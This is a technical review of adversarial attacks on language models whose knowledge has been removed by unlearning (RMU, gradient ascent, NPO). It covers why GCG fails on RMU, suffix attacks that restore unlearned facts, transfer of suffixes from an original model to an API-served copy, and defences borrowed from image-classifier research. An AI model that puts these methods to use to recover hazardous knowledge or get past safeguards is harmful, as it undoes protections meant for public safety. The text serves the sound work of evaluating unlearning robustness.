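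In this simple model, the gradient is tiny but still points towards lower values of *z*, so by itself it would rank the tokens correctly. But the error ε also has a gradient, which describes how a swap alters the details of the scrambled state. Those changes may slightly raise or lower the loss without restoring any of the model's knowledge. When the gradient that leads out of the noise is thousands of times smaller than usual, the gradient of ε can easily dominate the ranking and make the combined gradient uninformative.

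The search is also harder because GCG changes one token at a time. If the noise disappears only after several tokens have changed, each swap may show no benefit when GCG tests it alone. The search would then have to accept several such swaps before reaching the point where the noise disappears.

The detailed evidence for the step comes from a single prompt, but it has some broader support. Łucki and colleagues compared hidden states from WMDP questions and Wikitext along the two directions in which they varied most. The two groups were almost completely separate, as expected if the noise is usually either on or off. However, they dropped the first 40 tokens of every question to ensure the noise was already present, so the comparison leaves out the tokens where the change happens.

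Łucki and colleagues' conversations with the RMU model also suggest that its output can break down more gradually. When they asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the model began with sensible advice about washing hands, then made spelling mistakes, then produced meaningless phrases and finally broken fragments. The words "viruses" and "pathogens" caused similar breakdowns. Łucki and colleagues suspect a feedback loop, in which a mildly hazardous word leads the model to write more hazardous words, which add more noise. If so, some prompts may only partly disrupt the model, and the gradient would be more useful for those prompts.

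### A suffix comes too late

RMU causes another problem for the standard attack, which places its string after the question. Models such as Zephyr and Yi use causal attention, in which a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones. A suffix therefore can't change the question's hidden states at any layer. If a word in the question triggers the noise, the suffix can't repair the damage to that word or the rest of the question.

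The suffix can still change its own hidden states and those of the reply. This is enough to overcome a refusal, but in an RMU model, the suffix and the reply are computed from scrambled hidden states of the question, and their own hidden states are noisy too.

A suffix that works might still exist. Attention in the layers before the ones RMU changes can still carry intact information about the question to later positions, and a suffix might in principle help the reply use it. But the suffix would also have to keep the noise out of its own tokens and the reply, and the later layers would still get scrambled hidden states wherever they attended to the question.

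A prefix can influence every hidden state of the question. Łucki and colleagues optimised prefixes for this reason, hoping to stop the model from recognising the topic as hazardous. Huu-Tien and colleagues use a suffix as the example in their derivation, but the mathematics doesn't depend on its position. The derivation equally implies that a prefix would fail, so it can't explain any difference between prefixes and suffixes.

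### A target that the model can reach without recovering

Even with an excellent gradient, GCG would face another difficulty, because its standard loss relies on the model continuing from an agreeable opening. Łucki and colleagues tested this assumption on the RMU model by prefilling, which means writing the start of the reply themselves and letting the model continue. They supplied correct answers of various lengths, but the model still produced degenerate text each time. They concluded that a straightforward use of GCG is "doomed to fail".

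That verdict is slightly too strong. Prefilling shows that a correct opening isn't enough to remove the noise, but a string that made the opening likely might work by removing the noise, and the rest of the answer could then follow. However, the loss doesn't distinguish such a string from one that merely gets the scrambled model to repeat words from the prompt. Such repetition may explain the partly correct opening in the biology run of the 2024 test.

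Łucki and colleagues therefore warn that GCG can make noise-based unlearning look more successful than it is.

### What a bad shortlist costs

A rough calculation shows how much GCG relies on its shortlist when useful swaps are rare. It assumes a suffix of 20 positions, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the size of Zephyr-7B's), a shortlist of *k* = 256 tokens per position and *B* = 512 candidates per step. It also assumes that exactly one of the 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps lowers the loss.

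If the gradient puts that swap on the shortlist of 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, GCG should find it in about 10 steps, because each step tests 512 of them. If the shortlist is no better than a random selection, the 512 candidates are effectively drawn at random from all 640,000 swaps, and the search needs about 1,250 steps. Ten such improvements in a row would take about 100 steps with the useful shortlist and 12,500 with the random one.

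Yi-34B, the model in the 2024 test, has a vocabulary twice as large. Random selection would take about 2,500 steps to find a single useful swap, as many as the whole test ran.

A consistently wrong gradient could hurt the attack more than a random one. If it ranks the useful token below the top 256 at every step, GCG never tests that token. The suffix also drifts because GCG adopts a candidate at every step, even if all of them raise the loss, so a swap that would have helped at one step may no longer help at the next.

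These figures are only illustrative, since the number of useful swaps in a real model is unknown and changes as the string changes. But the calculation shows that the gradient matters more when useful swaps are rare. If 100 of the 640,000 swaps lowered the loss, random selection would find one in about 12 steps, and a good shortlist would save little time. This may partly explain why Pandya and colleagues found similar losses with and without gradient guidance in their work on prompt injection. Useful swaps are probably much rarer on an RMU model, where a swap may have almost no effect until the noise recedes.

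### How accurate the gradient has to be

Even a ranking that correlates only weakly with the true scores saves a lot of search compared with a random one. In the same illustration, suppose that the one useful token has the best true score of all 32,000 at its position, that scores follow a bell curve, and that the ranking's errors are independent from step to step. The table shows how often the token would make the shortlist at different correlations between the estimated and true scores.

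| Correlation | Chance of making the shortlist | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.4 | 19% | about 50 |
| 0.1 | 2% | about 460 |
| 0 | 0.8% | 1,250 |

With a correlation of 0.4, most of the variation in the estimated scores is error, but the search is still more than 20 times faster than with random shortlists. With a correlation of 0.1, most of that speedup is gone.

Ciosek and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient with a prediction from the model's hidden states, and their results suggest that a rough gradient is also enough in practice. They point out that the prediction only has to place enough useful tokens somewhere in the top *k*. They used 64 tokens per position and 25 steps, so the attack had fairly few chances to make up for a bad ranking. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, GCG succeeded on 60% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B with exact gradients and on 69%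 with predicted ones. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 21% with both.

Ciosek and colleagues don't report how closely the predicted gradients matched the exact ones in these GCG runs. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, where they changed the embeddings directly instead of swapping tokens, the cosine similarity was between 0.33 and 0.43. The predictions were therefore about 65 to 70 degrees off, and only about 60% of their entries had the correct sign. Higher similarity also didn't always mean more successful attacks. On HarmBench, the predictor with a similarity of 0.33 produced successful attacks on 20.7% of prompts, compared with 12.6% for the predictor with a similarity of 0.39.

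*GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a gradient-based search for tokens that language models handle badly, also attributes this tolerance to GCG's large batch of candidates. HotFlip tests only one token per iteration, so a wrong prediction wastes the whole iteration. *GlitchMiner* avoids large batches by restricting each search to a small neighbourhood of tokens, where the first-order estimate is more accurate. This restriction would help less on the flat part of a step, where the estimate may be accurate but still show almost no difference between tokens.

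All of this evidence comes from models without RMU, and it doesn't show how GCG performs without any gradient information. Ciosek and colleagues tried random suffixes, which they drew once and never improved. These worked on 5.9% of HarmBench prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama-2-7B, far below GCG's rates.

The random-token attack that Howe and colleagues used as a baseline has a similar limitation, since each attempt starts afresh. They allowed it 1,280 attempts and ran GCG for 2 to 10 iterations of 128 candidates each, so ten iterations also tested 1,280 candidates. GCG was the stronger attack. After the researchers trained small models to resist random tokens, GCG's success rate on them fell only from above 95% to somewhat below 75%. However, the baseline lacks both GCG's gradient and its ability to build on earlier progress, so the experiment can't show how much of GCG's advantage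 comes from the gradient.

A better experiment would run GCG on an RMU model with random shortlists and keep everything else the same, including the exact evaluation. If the loss fell at least as fast with random shortlists as with gradient-based ones, the gradient would be uninformative. If the loss fell with neither, the more likely obstacle would be a flat loss around the starting string, and a better gradient for the same loss would not make the attack work.

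## Suffix attacks on models unlearned through their outputs

RMU hinders GCG by scrambling the model's hidden states. Many other unlearning methods work on the model's outputs, making the unwanted text less probable, and set no target for the hidden states. This training doesn't push different questions towards one fixed vector, so the argument that GCG gets no useful gradient doesn't apply. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried a GCG-style search on models of this kind and recovered some of the unlearned facts. Suffixes trained on the original model worked about as well as those trained on the unlearned one.

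### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to a text *y* after a prompt *x*. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set and raises this loss. That is the same as minimising

L_GA = E[ log π_θ(*y*|*x*) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and E is the average over the forget set.

This loss has no lower bound. It is about −0.7 when the unwanted text has a probability of one half, −6.9 at one in a thousand and −13.8 at one in a million. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, for a simple classifier, the gradient stays about the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted answer. Training therefore keeps changing the model when it has nothing left to unlearn. General performance soon drops to zero and the model writes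 gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Adding ordinary training on a retain set, a method known as gradient difference, also led to collapse in their experiments.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a fix. They started from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO has no preferred answers and treats every text in the forget set as a rejected one. Its loss is

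L_NPO = (2/β) · E[ log(1 + (π_θ(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*))^β) ]

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the original. The ratio inside the brackets, *r*, starts at 1 and falls as the unwanted text becomes less likely. Adding 1 to it stops the loss from falling below zero, because the logarithm then approaches zero as *r* does. Without the added 1, the formula would be gradient ascent again, apart from constants, and the loss would have no lower limit.

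The number β controls how soon the training eases off. NPO's gradient is the gradient of L_GA with each example multiplied by a weight:

W = 2*r*^β / (*r*^β + 1)

The factor 2/β in front makes W start at 1 for any β, so the two methods begin identically. With β = 1, W has dropped to about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less likely than before, and that example contributes little to further training. With β = 0.1, W is still 0.77 at that point. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

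Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about 200 invented authors. Models trained with gradient ascent tended to repeat words or write nonsense. Models trained with NPO and a retain loss gave fluent but wrong answers, as a model that had never seen the facts probably would.

We can infer little about what a model still knows from a fluent wrong answer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that fine-tunes a gradient-ascent model to reproduce the original model's internal activations on the forget set. Accuracy returned almost to its original level, and the paper concludes that unlearning through outputs leaves the internal representations "essentially intact". But the attack copied from the original model, which may have supplied some of the recovered knowledge. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*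 (2025) gives another reason to expect the knowledge to survive. Developers tend to run these methods with small learning rates, which keep the weights close to their original values.

Making the target answer unlikely doesn't weaken GCG's gradient at the output, and nothing in NPO's loss is designed to weaken or scramble that gradient as it propagates back to the input tokens.

### The Dynamic Unlearning Attack

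In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) used NPO to make ten unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. Each version had to forget a different target from RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge about subjects such as the novelist Stephen King. The model learned these facts in its original training, unlike the facts about TOFU's invented authors.

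Yuan and colleagues' Dynamic Unlearning Attack follows GCG closely. The main change is that it targets the forgotten answer itself instead of an agreeable opening to the response. They also trained each suffix on several questions so that it might work on other questions, and ran up to 100 steps.

They varied two things. One was the model on which they trained the suffix, either the unlearned model or the original. The other was how much the attacker knew about the test:

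| Setting | Questions used to train the suffix |
|---|---|
| Within query | The test questions themselves |
| Cross query | Other questions about the same target, written by GPT-4 |
| Cross target | Questions about different targets, with five further unlearned models |

For comparison, GPT-4 also rewrote the test questions according to hand-made rules, adding a request or some context before each question. Yuan and colleagues call this a static attack.

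One example concerns where Stephen King's family settled when he was 11. The original model correctly answered Durham, Maine. The unlearned model named Stratford, Connecticut, and answered "Ohio" when the question was rewritten. With the suffix attached, it gave the right town again. The same suffix also brought back the title of one of King's story collections.

### How much the suffixes recovered

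The paper's main result is that the attack recovered the knowledge for 55.2% of questions without access to the unlearned model. This figure overstates the effect in two ways.

The experiment scored each reply by ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the reply in the same order. "Durham" alone would score 50% if the correct answer were "Durham, Maine", and extra words don't lower the score. An average of 55.2% therefore doesn't mean that the model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

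The unlearned models also scored well above zero before the attack. In the paper's benchmark table, NPO lowers the average score on question-and-answer probes from 70.3 to 39.0. The largest gain from any suffix was 15.25 points, so if the table describes the same ten models, the attack restored a little under half of what NPO removed.

That largest gain came in the within-query setting. The suffixes were less effective in the cross-query and cross-target settings, but they still outperformed the rewritten questions. Yuan and colleagues plot the scores for each setting as curves and don't list the final values.

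The weaker results are more informative. If an attacker trains a suffix to produce particular answers to particular questions, the search may put hints about those answers into the suffix, and a correct reply then proves little about the model's knowledge. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls this answer-forcing, and avoids it in its own tests by training only universal prompts. A cross-target suffix can't contain the answer, because the answer wasn't used in the search. Any gain must come from the model's knowledge or from a change in the style of its replies that happens to suit the scoring.

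A stricter control would run the same attack on a model that never learned the facts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on a model designed from the start to allow unlearning. The paper uses GCG to find the shortest prefix that makes the model reproduce passages from the Harry Potter books, then divides the passage's length by the prefix's. A high ratio means the model supplied much of the text itself. With the relevant components switched off, the model matched one retrained without the books. Yuan and colleagues had no such baseline, and retraining Llama-3 without Stephen King would have been far too expensive.

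### Why suffixes carry over from the original model

Suffixes trained on the original model did nearly as well as those trained on the unlearned one, and they did better in the cross-query setting. It isn't obvious what a suffix could learn from the original model, since that model already answers most of the questions.

The attack can still find a suffix that makes the right answer more likely. Suppose the original model gives the right answer with a probability of 88%, which is a log-odds of 2 (the logarithm of the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one). Suppose unlearning subtracts 3 from the log-odds and the suffix adds 2 in both models.

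| Model | Without suffix | With suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 98% |
| Unlearned | 27% | 73% |

The suffix seems almost useless on the model used to produce it, yet it recovers the answer on the other one. This requires only that the suffix affect both models similarly, which is plausible when one is a lightly modified copy of the other.

Work on ordinary jailbreaks supports this. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, used GCG to make adversarial prompts on several open models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Prompts worked best on fine-tuned versions of the model they were made on. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models in pairs, using 10,329 adversarial inputs. They judged two models similar if both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their hidden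 states. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. When they trained one model to imitate another's replies to harmless prompts, the two became more similar and jailbreaks transferred better, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

These experiments tested ways of getting past refusals, so they support the explanation for unlearned models only by analogy. Yuan and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly, which they could have done by, for instance, comparing how a suffix shifts the hidden states of both models.

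Suppose a company unlearns an openly available model and either offers the result only through an API or makes its gradients useless. An attacker can still download the original model, use its gradients to find a suffix, and send that suffix to the unlearned model. Keeping the original private would make this harder, but the imitation experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests that an attacker could build a substitute from harmless conversations alone.

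Yuan and colleagues attacked only models unlearned through their outputs, and it is less clear that the same trick would work on RMU. A similarity score based on harmless prompts would rate an RMU model and its original as very similar, even though they differ on hazardous text, where the attack has to work. A suffix found on the original model also wouldn't have been selected for switching off RMU's noise, because the original model has none.

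### Models that resist because they are damaged

Models unlearned through their outputs sometimes resist prompt attacks better than RMU models do. Che and colleagues ran five such attacks, including GCG, on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology. The best attack raised the gradient-difference model's WMDP accuracy only from 25% to 27%, while it raised the RMU model's from 26% to 34%.

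But the gradient-difference model could hardly hold a conversation. It scored 1.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of longer answers, compared with 6.8 for RMU and 7.8 for the original. It also still had the knowledge, since direct changes to its internals brought accuracy back to 67%. Che and colleagues gave GCG only 10 to 50 steps, so a failed attack in their tests is weaker evidence than a successful one.

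Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found something similar with NPO, which held up better than RMU against a strengthened version of GCG. They suspect that damage to the model's ability to write makes it less responsive to attacks. When their NPO model answered a WMDP question in its own words instead of choosing a letter, it repeated one meaningless string. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, an NPO model solved none of a set of school mathematics problems, while an RMU model solved 90%. Their similar scores on multiple-choice tests hid this difference.

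The NPO models in Yuan's attack scored much better on reasoning and fluency, close to the original model, but they had also forgotten less. So the strength of the unlearning matters as well as the method, and a low score under attack means little unless the model can still write. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that an NPO model trained to forget WMDP biology kept producing unwanted content under several jailbreaks. However, another language model judged whether the replies were harmful, and a reply can sound harmful without being correct.

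### Latent adversarial unlearning

Yuan and colleagues also proposed a remedy based on adversarial training, which usually means attacking a model during training and teaching it to withstand the attacks. Running a token search for every batch of training text would be very slow, so they attack the hidden states instead. They reason that a suffix can affect the model only by shifting its hidden states, and that these shifts are easy to optimise because they are continuous.

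Each round of latent adversarial unlearning has two stages. In the attack stage, the weights stay fixed while gradient steps find a vector δ that, added to the hidden states at one layer, makes the forgotten answer as likely as possible. In the defence stage, δ stays fixed and the weights change to make the answer unlikely again. If *L* is the prediction loss on the forgotten answer, this amounts to

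max over θ of E[ min over δ of *L*(θ, δ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ κ

Without the limit κ on its length, the shift δ could force almost any output. Yuan and colleagues added δ at layer 4 and took six steps in each attack stage. Applying the procedure to gradient ascent and NPO gives AdvGA and AdvNPO.

The table shows ROUGE-L scores on RWKU for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Neighbouring questions ask about related facts that the model should still know. The methods in the last two rows add a retain loss, which keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original model's.

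| Model | Forgotten facts (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| AdvNPO with retain loss | 19.5 | 69.4 |

AdvNPO forgets far more than NPO and barely changes general reasoning, but it also loses more neighbouring facts. The paper's abstract reports that loss as less than 11.6%, which may be an average, since AdvNPO without a retain loss loses 15.7% relative to plain NPO. AdvGA did worse still on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where gradient ascent had already cut the score on neighbouring facts from 72.0 to 41.4 and AdvGA scored 41% below that. It isn't clear how much of AdvNPO's advantage comes from the adversary, because nobody trained plain NPO until it had done the same damage to neighbouring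 facts. Even a random δ with no attack steps improved on plain NPO.

When Yuan and colleagues attacked each model with suffixes trained on that model, the undefended models gained nearly twice as many points as the defended ones. Suffixes trained on the original model consistently had little effect on the defended models, so the defensive training seems to have weakened transfer as well.

The suffix attack was in one sense unfamiliar to the models, since their training used shifted hidden states and never a suffix. The models also did better on RWKU's hand-written adversarial questions, where AdvNPO scored 12.0 and NPO 35.3 (lower is better). But the suffix test covered only the within-query setting, and Yuan and colleagues didn't try fine-tuning the defended models or optimising their input embeddings.

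Other groups have tested the same kind of training on top of RMU, with discouraging results. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the best prompt attack raised WMDP accuracy to 39% on RMU with latent adversarial training, compared with 34% on plain RMU. Fan and colleagues also found no consistent benefit. They plotted the forget-set loss around the trained weights, saw an irregular surface, and concluded that the training protects the model only locally. AdvNPO may do better because it starts from a different method, but neither group tested it.

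## The 2018 image-classifier defences that hid their gradients

Six years before RMU appeared, image-classifier researchers had encountered defences that spoil an attacker's gradients. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and an adversarial example is a picture altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. The standard attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that makes the correct class less likely, and repeats. A distortion bound limits the total change, for example to 8/256 of each pixel's range, so that the picture looks the same to a person.

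*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients: adversarial examples still existed, but the gradient no longer led to them. The paper's new attacks broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partially.

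The other two defences used adversarial training, and the researchers couldn't push either below the accuracy its developers had claimed. The better one still classified 47% of images correctly under attack. A failed attack on an image classifier can therefore reflect real robustness, and the problem is recognising when it doesn't.

### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Shattered gradients come from operations that have no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A small change to the pixel doesn't change the code unless the value crosses a threshold, where the code jumps. The encoding's developers designed an attack for such codes, and it left the classifier with 50% accuracy.

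Athalye and colleagues ran the real model in the forward pass, but in the backward pass they replaced each jump with a ramp, whose slope gave them a gradient. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The gradient was slightly wrong, but attacks using it still brought the model's accuracy down to 0%.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One of the seven defences randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one draw was unreliable for the next. When its developers attacked it using a small set of fixed draws, it kept 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), and reduced accuracy to zero.

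Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. Before classifying a picture, Defense-GAN cleans it up by replacing it with the closest one that an image generator can produce, which it finds through many steps of gradient descent. An attacker who computes a gradient back through all those steps gets one that is far too small or too large.

The remedy is reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches over a different set of variables, here the generator's input instead of the pixels. Every candidate is then a picture that the generator can produce, which a perfect clean-up would leave unchanged. This search always found adversarial examples, but Defense-GAN's actual clean-up is imperfect and changed them enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time, the study's only partial break.

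None of these remedies applies directly to RMU. RMU draws its random vector once, before training, so there is no randomness to average over. BPDA needs a substitute that has usable gradients and closely matches the layers it replaces. The original model's layers are the obvious candidate, but they match RMU's layers only on ordinary text, and the attack has to work on hazardous text.

### The warning signs, translated to tokens

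Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. The table pairs each sign with an equivalent test for an unlearned language model.

| Sign in an image classifier | Test on an unlearned language model | Does the sign keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Compare the string after one round of swaps with the string after many | Hardly |
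| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | Compare GCG with reworded questions and with strings found on another model | Yes, with false alarms |
| Unbounded attacks stay below 100% success | Let the attacker write any prompt, and check whether accuracy returns to the original model's level | No |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples | Try random strings or swaps, with as many forward passes as GCG uses | Yes, if it finds any |
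| A larger distortion bound doesn't raise success | Allow a longer string | Only in part |

The comparison of one-step and iterative attacks depends on continuous inputs, where one large step can jump over bumps in the loss that trap an attack taking many small steps. GCG swaps tokens, and every swap is already a large jump. Also, if the best string from a GCG run is kept, its loss can't be higher than the loss after the first round.

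The test with unbounded attacks assumes that a successful input must exist. An attacker who may change every pixel can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is faulty. Defense-GAN showed this sign, since its developers' unbounded attack fooled even their weakest model only 30% of the time.

Text attacks usually have no such bound to remove. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a prompt can simply contain the harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which reveals no new weakness. If we exclude such prompts, a successful one may not exist. A model that has truly lost the facts will stay near 25% on WMDP whatever the attacker writes, so a low score fits both effective unlearning and a failed search, even when the attacker uses longer strings. Longer strings also give GCG more positions to search with the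 same number of candidates.

Testing GCG on a model with a known working string would remove some of this ambiguity. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) suggest trying new attacks on models deliberately built to be breakable. For RMU, a developer could train a copy whose scrambling switches off when a known phrase comes before the question. A working string would then exist, so if GCG found none, the fault would lie with the search.

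The comparisons with black-box attacks and random sampling are more reliable, because a success by the supposedly weaker attack proves that inputs that fool the model exist. Thermometer encoding failed the black-box comparison. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different model.

Yuan and colleagues' suffix attack on NPO models showed a similar pattern. In the cross-query setting, suffixes trained on the original model worked better than those trained on the unlearned one. These models therefore fail a check recommended by Carlini and colleagues, that transferred attacks should succeed less often than white-box ones.

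But GCG is weak enough that a black-box attack may beat it even on a model with useful gradients, so this sign of hidden gradients can be misleading. Rando and colleagues describe token search as close to random search and note that people still find better attacks by hand.

This sign of hidden gradients can also be absent. Łucki and colleagues report that black-box techniques such as few-shot prompting (putting worked examples in the prompt) recovered at most a moderate amount of the missing knowledge from RMU models, while white-box methods recovered most of it.

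Random sampling is informative only when it finds a working attack. Zephyr-7B's vocabulary allows about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens, so 100,000 failed attempts are very weak evidence that no attack exists. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure even in a system that fails on one in a billion inputs.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) uses a more direct test. It plots an image classifier's loss along a direction that leads to a known adversarial example, and shows a spiky surface with many dips where gradient descent would get stuck. For RMU, a researcher could take a string known to work and swap its tokens into GCG's starting string one at a time, measuring the loss after each swap. If the loss stayed level until the last few swaps, GCG would have had no gradual decrease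 to follow. This test needs a working string, so it can explain GCG's failure only after another attack has succeeded.

### A defence that passed the checklist

Researchers soon began to accept a defence's robustness as real if the defence showed none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how strong the noise should be. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

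Popovic and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without the noise, using adversarial training for both. In one comparison, the plain network scored 50.9% under a ten-step attack and the noisy one 60.6%. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's score dropped to 44.5%, below the plain network's. All 16 noisy networks they tested showed the same reversal under the ten-step attack.

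The noise had made adversarial examples harder to find but no rarer. Popovic and colleagues relied on the developers' report for the five checks and didn't repeat them. The noisy networks kept most of the robustness that came from adversarial training, but the five checks didn't detect that the extra ten points came from obfuscated gradients.

The list of signs may not cover every case, as its creators warned, and Carlini and colleagues call their own, much longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". So an RMU model that showed none of the signs could still have an uninformative gradient.

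### Adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues recommend testing every defence with an adaptive attack. The attacker designs it after the defence is final, knows how the defence works, and may do anything the threat model allows. A threat model is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Averaging over the noise in Parametric Noise Injection is a simple adaptive attack.

By this standard, slowing an attacker down is not robustness. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence gains nothing if adversarial examples take ten seconds to find instead of one. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, however, counts the extra work an attacker must do as part of RMU's protection. Enough extra work can protect a system, as it does in cryptography. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a defence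 lacks this kind of security if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in 24 hours. The GCG test on Yi-34B used much less computation than that, running for about seven hours on one GPU.

An attack can also be called adaptive without being tailored to the defence it tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences against adversarial examples in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and nearly all of those defences had come with an adaptive evaluation. Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own.

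Another common fault was a loss that didn't measure the attack's success, so an attack could minimise it perfectly and still fail. GCG's usual loss has this fault on RMU, because the model can produce the agreeable opening and then write gibberish. One remedy Tramèr and colleagues used was a loss that makes the network's inner-layer values match those of a chosen ordinary picture.

Unlearning research now shows some of the same habits. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a new method with the attacks that Łucki and colleagues developed. These attacks are a harder test than standard GCG, but they were designed for other methods. *BLADE* (2026) still cites low success rates for GCG suffixes as evidence of resilience, although the method's protection weakens when an attacker fine-tunes the model on the forget set.

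Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have fared no better. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve of them with adaptive attacks and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most, though most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

AI agents now do part of the work of adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues argued nobody could automate. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents broke 87% of image defences written as exercises and 37% of real ones. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised language-model attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

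### How far the analogy with RMU goes

As with the seven defences, a standard gradient attack on RMU failed and an adaptive one later succeeded. The standard attack probably failed for a similar reason, but nobody has published the measurements of RMU's token gradient that would confirm this.

The two kinds of defence have different aims, however. An image defence is meant to keep the classifier's answer correct under attack, so the attacker wins with any wrong answer. Researchers had learned from experience that attackers can almost always find one, so they had reason to distrust a failed attack. Unlearning is meant to remove the answer from the model, and if it has done so, every attack should fail.

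If an unlearned model has obfuscated gradients, GCG's failure can't count as evidence that the facts were erased, but they may still be gone. RMU would scramble the hidden states, and probably spoil the gradient, even in a model whose later layers had lost the facts. Only an attack that recovers the facts without supplying them can show that the model still has them.

It also takes more evidence to show that an attack worked on an unlearned model than on an image classifier. One misclassified picture shows that an adversarial example exists, but one correct answer on WMDP could be a lucky guess. An attack on an unlearned model therefore has to raise accuracy over many questions, and it can be expected to reach at most the original model's score.

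Carlini and colleagues add that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. RMU's threat model is an attacker who works through an API. A white-box attack can refute the claim that RMU removed the knowledge from the weights, but it doesn't show that an API user could extract that knowledge, unless the attacker can develop the attack on another copy of the model.

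## The ETH Zurich and Princeton attack with a changed objective

Łucki and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Princeton adapted GCG to attack unlearned language models and called their version enhanced GCG. With a single adversarial prefix, it raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%. The original model, before unlearning, scored 64.4%. The paper first appeared in 2024, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025.

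The team wanted to know whether unlearning differs from ordinary safety training. If unlearning removes knowledge and safety training only teaches a model to withhold it, the same attack should recover much more from a safety-trained model than from an unlearned one.

### The three protected models

The RMU model was the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had publicly released. For comparison, Łucki and colleagues trained their own versions of Zephyr-7B. They used NPO as a second unlearning method and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which NPO is based on, as an example of safety training.

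GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote the training questions. It produced about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from each of WMDP's forget and retain collections in biology and cybersecurity. For DPO, the preferred answer to a hazardous question was one of 80 stock refusals, and the rejected answer was the correct one. The loss can be written as

L_DPO = (1/β) · E[ log(1 + (*r*_correct / *r*_refusal)^β) ]

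Each *r* is an answer's probability divided by its probability in a frozen copy of the original model, as in NPO. NPO's loss doesn't contain *r*_refusal, so it can fall only if the correct answer becomes less likely. DPO's loss can also fall if the refusal becomes more likely. With β = 1, it starts at 0.69 and drops to 0.01 if the refusal becomes a hundred times more likely and the correct answer stays as likely as before. A model can therefore reach a low DPO loss without losing any facts.

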